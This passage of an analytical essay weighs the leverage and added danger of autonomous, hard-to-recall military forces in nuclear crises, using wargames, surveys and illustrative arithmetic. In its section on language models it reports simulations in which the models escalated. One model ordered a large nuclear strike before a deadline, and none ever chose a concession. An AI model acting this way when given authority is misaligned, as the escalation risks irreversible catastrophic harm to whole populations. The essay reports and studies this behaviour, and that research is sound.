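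Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. They also suggested that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. Both findings could be true, since an ally and an enemy may judge the same force differently. The second is more hopeful than Leys' argument about robot sentries in Korea.

Most important here, they expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict down. If so, a rival could use its few minutes to make a concession, and the boats might carry on regardless.

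This was an exploratory study of one wargame, so it shows that fast machines can cause unintended escalation but not how often they would. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would need to randomly assign fast systems to some teams and slow ones to others. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games from 2023 that used random assignment, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. But those games varied what the players knew about a rival's AI, not how long they had to decide.

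### Language models facing a deadline

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each playing the leader of a nuclear-armed state.

Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They picked their actions from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored all-out war at 1,000 and the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had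 an explicit deadline.

| Against the other two models | Open-ended | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | lost all 4 | won 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | won all 6 | won 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | won 1 of 4 | won 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack) with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear campaign on turn 19. Its stated reason was that it had to stop its opponent before turn 20. Claude's median stayed at around 850 with or without a deadline, so a deadline did not make every model more aggressive.

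No model chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made capitulation harder for the models than escalation. The game's rules may explain part of it, because the side that took the more escalatory action each turn gained territory, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. A model therefore had little to gain by conceding, whereas a real government may avoid a war by giving up a reef.

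The deadlines limited the number of turns, not how long a model could think on each one, so they are weaker evidence about decision time than they seem. Payne's result shows how models behave when they are about to lose their last chance to act, which is closer to fearing an early strike than to facing a fast missile. The deadlines also came with stories, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

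The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more violent one, and only that model would know it was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars started this way, hence the title of a critical essay, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. The number of all-out wars therefore depends heavily on how often Payne's program caused accidents.

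It is hard to infer from any of these results how a president or a general secretary would behave. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same US–China crisis, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed it. Newer models have since replaced the three that Payne tested and may behave differently. Human players are a better guide, but they know that nobody will die, and they are usually rested. Leaders in a real crisis might be more careful than the players, or they might panic. The games are more useful for finding ways a crisis could go wrong than for estimating how likely that is.

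### Whether AI can give time back

A computer might do every step in the brackets of the decision-time formula faster. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, used properly, could process warnings quickly and pass on leaders' orders reliably, giving them more time in a crisis. If it cut the other steps from 18 minutes to ten, leaders facing a missile that arrives in 30 minutes would have 20 minutes to decide instead of 12. If the missile arrived in ten minutes, they would have to decide instantly, but would no longer be eight minutes short.

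AI might also improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information, as *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes. So far this is mostly a possibility. Scharre and Depp reported in June 2026 that at the Pentagon, AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, although some work continued, including on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

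One obstacle, Schwartz and Horowitz point out, is that nuclear attacks have been too rare to provide much training data. A system trained on peacetime data might also fail in a crisis, when both sides' forces behave unusually. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes this difference between peacetime and crisis as one of the key challenges.

Automation bias could cancel out the benefit of extra decision time even if the AI worked well. Suppose AI gives leaders 20 minutes, enough for six checks, but people trust it so much that each check catches only 20 per cent of false alarms instead of 80. About 26 per cent of false alarms would get through all six checks, compared with less than 1 per cent after four careful checks in 12 minutes. In flight-simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues describe, people using very good but imperfect automation missed problems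 it did not flag, and sometimes trusted it over their own training.

Psychologist Paul Slovic and security scholar Herbert Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. A faster system may warn leaders sooner, but it may also deliver hundreds of images and reports that nobody has time to absorb. Leaders would then have less time for each fact, even with more time overall.

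Slovic and Lin also doubt that accurate information is enough. In an experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults chose between continuing a winnable ground war with Iran and ending it with a nuclear strike on a city. The strike had 31.6 per cent support when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6 per cent in a separate group told it would kill two million. Slovic and Lin attribute this to psychic numbing, in which larger death tolls stop feeling larger beyond a certain size.

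When respondents then saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using *some* nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent. The comparison made people more sensitive to the number of deaths, but it also made the smaller strike seem more acceptable. The experiment put no one under time pressure, so it doesn't show that haste causes numbing. It does suggest that leaders could use extra minutes badly, particularly if their advisers or software offer them poor options.

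If AI speeds up the rival's attack as much as it speeds up the defender's response, neither side gains decision time, and both depend more on machines. Faster warning is therefore a safer use of AI than faster attack, though the same computers can often do both.

### Hotlines and rules for autonomous forces

A hotline lets one government reach another faster. In the frigate example, the government that owns the malfunctioning boat could call the rival government within a minute and explain. The call would help little if the rival government could not reach its captain, who has authority to fire because his link is down. The two sides would need a second line between local commanders.

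Someone must also act on the message. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet after mistaking it for a missile. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer responsible gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, according to the investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. These people were on the same side and spoke the same language, while a rival calling during a crisis would also have to overcome the suspicion that the call was a trick.

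An incidents agreement would be meant to prevent emergencies. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which CNAS cites as one of the ways the United States and the Soviet Union tried to avoid miscalculation. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, to signal their manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. A version for autonomous forces could set rules for how drones approach crewed ships, when they may switch on targeting radars and how they identify themselves.

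Some of these rules would directly add decision time. If both sides agreed that drone boats must slow from 40 knots to 20 within ten nautical miles of a crewed ship, the frigate's warning time would double to 30 minutes, and the government would have 19 minutes to decide instead of four. An attacking boat would ignore the limit, but its speed would reveal its intent, and the captain could assess it sooner.

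Any radar can measure a boat's speed, so a speed limit would also be easier to check than the agreements Schelling doubted, which cover when to fire. The best candidates for an agreement are therefore rules about distance, speed and radar use, rather than about what the software must conclude before it fires.

Machines might even follow such rules more reliably than sailors do, as long as someone has written the rules down. CNAS observed in 2021 that a human commander can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system only follows its programming. Language models now handle broad instructions far better than the systems of 2021 did, but GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline is a reason to prefer a fixed speed limit to a general instruction to be careful.

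The main obstacle to an agreement is that a state using its boats to frighten a rival may not want the rival to have more time, because slower and more predictable boats put less pressure on the rival. The state might still sign if it feared losing its boats to a sudden attack, since the rules would give it time to explain an accident.

Other proposals would help more indirectly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards with AI in mind, which could uncover weak checks before a crisis. Chatham House wants all nuclear-armed states to renew talks on strategic stability and to adopt the Biden–Xi understanding on human control, although a promise of human control would not give the people in control more time to decide.

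The forces Schelling wanted, which can survive an attack without needing a warning, would give a state far more time to decide. A state can even build a delay into an automated system. By some accounts, Perimeter would have waited between 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt before going ahead, which could be longer than the flight of the missiles that triggered it.

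## Weighing the leverage against the added danger

A state that builds a delay into its boats, or keeps a dependable way to recall them, gives up some of their power to frighten. To decide whether that power is worth having, the state can compare the crisis it would expect with boats it can recall to the one it would expect with boats it can't. Its balance is

The net value of the leverage is the added chance that the rival yields times the value of the stake, minus two expected losses: the added chance of catastrophe times the harm it would cause, and the added chance of a strike on the boats times the loss from that strike.

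The numbers below are illustrative. The reef is worth 10 to the boats' owner, and a catastrophe would be a loss of 100. Being struck would be a loss of 20, which covers the boats, the lost dispute and any limited fighting that follows.

| | Recallable boats | Uncontrollable boats | Change | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival yields | 30% | 55% | +25 points | +2.5 |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 4% | +3 points | −3 |
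| Rival strikes the boats | 0% | 10% | +10 points | −2 |
| **Balance** | | | | **−2.5** |

The uncontrollable boats nearly double the owner's chance of getting the reef, but they leave the owner worse off, because the owner gains 2.5 and loses 5.

With these values, the chance of yielding must rise by ten percentage points to offset each extra point of catastrophe risk, and by two to offset each extra point in the risk of being struck. To break even, the owner would need the chance of yielding to rise by 50 points, to 80 per cent. A threat that always worked would raise it by only 70 points, so an added 7-point chance of catastrophe would cancel the benefit. Stopping the rival from striking would not be enough either, since the balance would still be −0.5.

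The formula omits the chance that a strike sets off the boats it misses. If one strike in ten did so and ended in catastrophe, the owner's loss would rise from 5 to about 6. The formula also includes only the owner's losses, although a catastrophe would hurt the rival and its neighbours too. A threat can therefore benefit the state that makes it and still leave everyone else worse off.

### What a nine-point effect is worth

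The 25-point rise in yielding is a guess. The nearest thing to a measurement is the survey in which British MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when a computer controlled the launch. If the chance that a government backs down rose by the same amount, automation would be worth 0.9 to the state making the threat. An added 0.9-point chance of catastrophe would cancel that gain, even if nobody attacked the launch system. Russia's loss from a nuclear war would surely be more than ten times what Estonia is worth to it. If that loss were 1,000 instead of 100, an added chance of 0.09 points, or less than one in a thousand, would cancel the gain.

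The MPs estimated a greater danger than that. Taken at face value, the small and statistically insignificant rise in their fear of accidents would mean a loss of nearly 2 for the threatening state, about twice its gain. The much larger rise among the public would mean a loss of 13.

The owner's leverage depends on how dangerous the rival thinks the force is, but the owner bears the real risk. The owner would therefore do best with a force that looks more dangerous than it is. But a rival that overestimates the danger may also doubt that a concession would end it.

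The nine-point figure is uncertain because only 117 MPs took part. A rough calculation from the published significance level suggests that the true effect among MPs could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 17 points, worth roughly 0 to 1.7.

People may also answer differently when the war is imaginary. Huddleston (2018), in *Think Ahead*, repeated a common experiment on audience costs, the penalty voters impose on a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. When asked what casualties they expected, people supported intervention less, and the estimated penalty shrank substantially. MPs facing a real war might likewise think harder about its costs whoever controlled the launch, so automation would make less difference. Huddleston was studying a different question, so the result is a reason to doubt the nine points but not a basis for a better estimate.

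An MP's opinion also doesn't directly determine what a government decides. A nine-point fall in support for crossing the line would end a majority if support started at 54 per cent, but might change nothing if it started at 70. In a fast crisis, a few ministers would probably decide before most MPs had said anything. Opinion can still matter indirectly. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters.

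One flaw could instead make the measured effect too small. Each MP answered questions about all three versions of the threat, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that people in this position may feel pressure to give consistent answers. But in the scenario, the automated system definitely existed and MPs had no option to attack it. Nine is therefore a reasonable number to try in the formula but a poor forecast of what any government would do.

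### Four kinds of nuclear crisis

The three changes in the formula also depend on each other and on the type of crisis the boats enter. Bell and Macdonald sort crises into four types using two questions, one about reasons for first use and one about control.

| Type | Reasons for first use | Control | Risk of nuclear use | Signalling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | Good | Lowest | Works, with conventional forces | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
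| Staircase | Strong | Good | Moderate, from deliberate use | Works, with conventional and nuclear forces | Kargil War, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Poor | Moderate, from loss of control | Works, but every step carries some nuclear risk | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | Poor | Highest | Hard | A future crisis between the United States and North Korea |

The incentive to use nuclear weapons first is strong when one side could lose its nuclear force to a first strike, or when a state plans to use nuclear weapons early to make up for weak conventional forces. Leaders must also believe that going first would help them. A crisis is hard to control when leaders lack firm command of their weapons, when neither side knows what would provoke the other, when conventional fighting affects nuclear forces, or when the governments cannot communicate reliably.

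The Kargil War shows that signalling can still be possible when a state has strong reasons for first use. Pakistan's plans relied on using nuclear weapons early against a stronger Indian army. India knew roughly what would trigger this, so it kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control in Kashmir, even though this led to Indian casualties. Pakistan also held back its reserves and kept its air force from crossing the line, and each side could see the other's limits.

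In 1962 neither superpower had much to gain from firing first, because each expected the other to be able to retaliate. But their leaders had much less control than they wanted. American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and its commander, who thought he was under attack, ordered his officers to prepare the weapon. Elsewhere, American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Official messages between the two governments took six hours to arrive. Signalling still worked, and Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said that the blockade was meant to send Khrushchev a political message, not to shoot Russians.

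Such a message works only if the other side can safely wait to interpret it. In a firestorm, a government may mistake an alert meant as a warning for the start of an attack, and it could lose its weapons if it waits to find out. The same steps therefore produce less leverage and more danger.

A state that manufactures risk is trying to create a brinkmanship crisis by loosening control without adding reasons to strike first. Autonomous forces can easily loosen control and add such reasons too. Boats that might disable the rival's missile submarines give the rival a reason to use its missiles early, and crowding boats into one harbour gives it a reason to attack them there. Bell and Macdonald accept that their two factors can affect each other, since a state with reasons to use nuclear weapons early may hand authority to battlefield commanders, weakening its own control. Autonomous forces can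 also produce the reverse effect, because poor control gives the rival a reason to attack.

Sinking a drone boat is still a far smaller step than using a nuclear weapon. An attack on the reef flotilla would become what Bell and Macdonald call a firestorm only if it involved nuclear forces, for instance because the boats shared a command network with those forces.

Some further illustrative numbers show what happens to the balance when the crisis changes type:

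| Crisis the owner gets | Added yielding | Added catastrophe | Added strikes | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmanship, as planned | 25 points | 1 point | 2 points | +1.1 |
| Firestorm | 10 points | 6 points | 25 points | −10 |

The owner has to deploy its boats before it knows which crisis it will face. With these numbers, about a one-in-ten chance of a firestorm is enough to cancel the expected gain.

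### What tips the balance

A force that can survive an attack helps its owner most directly, for the reasons Schelling gave. But a submersible that hides well from the rival may also be hard for its owner to contact, so it may remain dangerous after a settlement.

That would also keep the danger from ending when the rival complies, which is another condition the owner needs. In the reef example, the rival needed to be 92 per cent confident before striking, but only 87 per cent if a 5 per cent risk outlasted a concession. The owner doesn't know how confident the rival is, but suppose the owner thinks any figure from 74 to 94 per cent is equally likely. The chance of a strike is then 10 per cent if the danger ends with the concession and 35 per cent if it doesn't.

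Suppose also that the extra 25 points come entirely from cases in which the rival would otherwise have yielded. The chance of yielding then drops from 55 per cent to 30, the same as with recallable boats. The owner gains nothing and still loses 3 from the added risk of catastrophe and 7 from the risk of a strike. These losses exclude any disasters that happen after the rival has given up the reef. A timer that disabled each submersible after a few days could shorten this period of danger without making the boats easier to find, if the timer worked and the rival believed in it.

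The owner of autonomous forces is also safer threatening a rival whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike, because that rival can wait without losing its ability to retaliate. A state that fears losing its few missiles is much more likely to respond to the same threat with a nuclear strike.

But a secure rival may also be harder to coerce. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that stronger second-strike forces are the surest way for a nuclear-armed state to avoid being trapped by an automated threat. However, some MPs in their survey backed down even though Britain has nuclear weapons.

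A less destructive force would reduce the owner's losses in a catastrophe, but, as the reef example showed, it would also make the rival more willing to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that drones with conventional weapons carry much smaller risks than an automated nuclear system. If the owner lost 40 instead of 100 in a catastrophe at the reef, the balance in the main example would improve from −2.5 to −0.7. If the chance of a strike also doubled to 20 per cent, the balance would fall to −2.7, slightly worse than the original −2.5.

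The owner can also change its demand. If the reef were worth 20 to it instead of 10, and nothing else changed, it would break even. But a reef that is valuable to one side is usually valuable to the other, so the rival's resolve, in Powell's sense, would probably be higher too. The best demand is for something that matters a great deal to the owner and little to the rival, such as an end to the rival's patrols near the owner's coast. The owner might get that by offering something in return, without using uncontrollable boats.

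The owner should be especially wary if its boats are easy to find, if it can't call them off, if its rival's nuclear forces are vulnerable, or if it is already known to be the more determined side and could win without the boats.

### Whether such threats have ever worked

Supporters of brinkmanship can point to the Cuban missile crisis. The American alerts and blockade made war more likely, and Khrushchev knew it. He wrote to Kennedy about a tightening "knot of war", and two days later he agreed to remove the missiles. On this reading, he gave in because of a risk that both leaders hated, and a threat of deliberate nuclear war probably could not have persuaded him. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whose earlier work counted preemptive wars, disagrees.

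Reiter (2025) argues in *Untied Hands* that states do not tie their hands to make threats more effective, because they prefer to keep enough flexibility to avoid wars they don't want. One chapter finds that inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945, and that none of the few instances came from a state deliberately creating risk to make a commitment more credible. It also finds that leaders did not practice brinkmanship in the Berlin, Taiwan Strait or Cuban crises, because they had both the motive and the ability to control escalation. According to a note on the book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the record contains essentially no case in which brinkmanship led to successful coercion, and states rarely let computers start wars.

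If Reiter is right, there is no clear historical evidence that the tactic makes a rival more likely to yield, and governments that could have deliberately created risk have generally judged it a bad idea. Inadvertent war has been rare, but Reiter attributes this to leaders' control. A state that gives up control of its boats therefore cannot infer from that record that the added chance of catastrophe is small.

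Bell and Macdonald disagree with Reiter about Cuba, which they consider a true case of brinkmanship. But they think the crisis ended peacefully partly through luck, so a state deciding whether to repeat the gamble should count the ways it could have gone wrong as well as how it ended. The American victory was also incomplete, since in their view Kennedy's concessions over Cuba and Turkey left the Soviet Union better off than before the crisis. If the winner gets only half of what it wanted, the 2.5 in the main example becomes 1.25.

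Using force to send signals has also gone badly against a determined target. According to Gavin, Schelling's ideas reached the Johnson administration through his friend John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, and helped inspire the graduated bombing of North Vietnam. The bombing was meant to give North Vietnam an incentive to stop supporting the insurgency in the South, but the support continued. The campaign is only indirect evidence because it relied mainly on inflicting pain rather than on a shared risk of disaster, but it shows how badly a government can misjudge what its rival will endure.

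Autonomous forces might still be able to coerce a rival, but the case for a large gain in leverage rests mostly on theory and a few surveys, while the ways a crisis could get out of control are well documented.

### Fewer crises, but worse ones

The arithmetic so far applies only once a crisis has begun. Perhaps the best argument for manufactured risk is that it would make crises rarer, because both governments would be too frightened to start one.

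Bell and Macdonald's framework gives this some support. They expect leaders to enter the more dangerous kinds of crisis only over more important interests, and firestorms to be the rarest kind. They attribute China's willingness to provoke a confrontation at Doklam, where little was at stake, partly to the low risk of nuclear war. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued more generally during the Cold War that states may feel freer to fight smaller wars when all-out nuclear war seems very unlikely. A slightly higher risk of nuclear war might therefore prevent some smaller conflicts.

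Crises would have to become much rarer to offset the added danger. Suppose the two states have a crisis once every five years, and each carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If uncontrollable boats raise that chance to 4 per cent, crises would have to become four times rarer, or one every 20 years, just to keep the danger the same. If the owner also counts the risk of a strike, its expected loss from these dangers rises from 1 to 6 per crisis, and crises would have to fall to one every 30 years.

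Boats on patrol can also cause an accident when there is no crisis. In this example, a 0.2 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe in peacetime would equal the risk from all the original crises combined, so the boats would not make catastrophe less likely even if they prevented every crisis. An owner could reduce that danger by keeping them in port until a dispute began, but launching them then would itself be alarming.

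Fear may not keep the peace anyway. The Kargil War began a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's leaders evidently expected India to hold back. If each government thinks the other will be more frightened, the danger may encourage both to act aggressively.

When mutual fear does prevent a confrontation, it favours the side that already holds what is in dispute. If the rival occupies the reef, it stays there. The owner of the boats may be safer, but it doesn't get the reef, so it cannot count both the 2.5 from winning a crisis and the benefit of never having one. The argument is therefore much more useful to a state that wants to keep a reef than to one that wants to take it.
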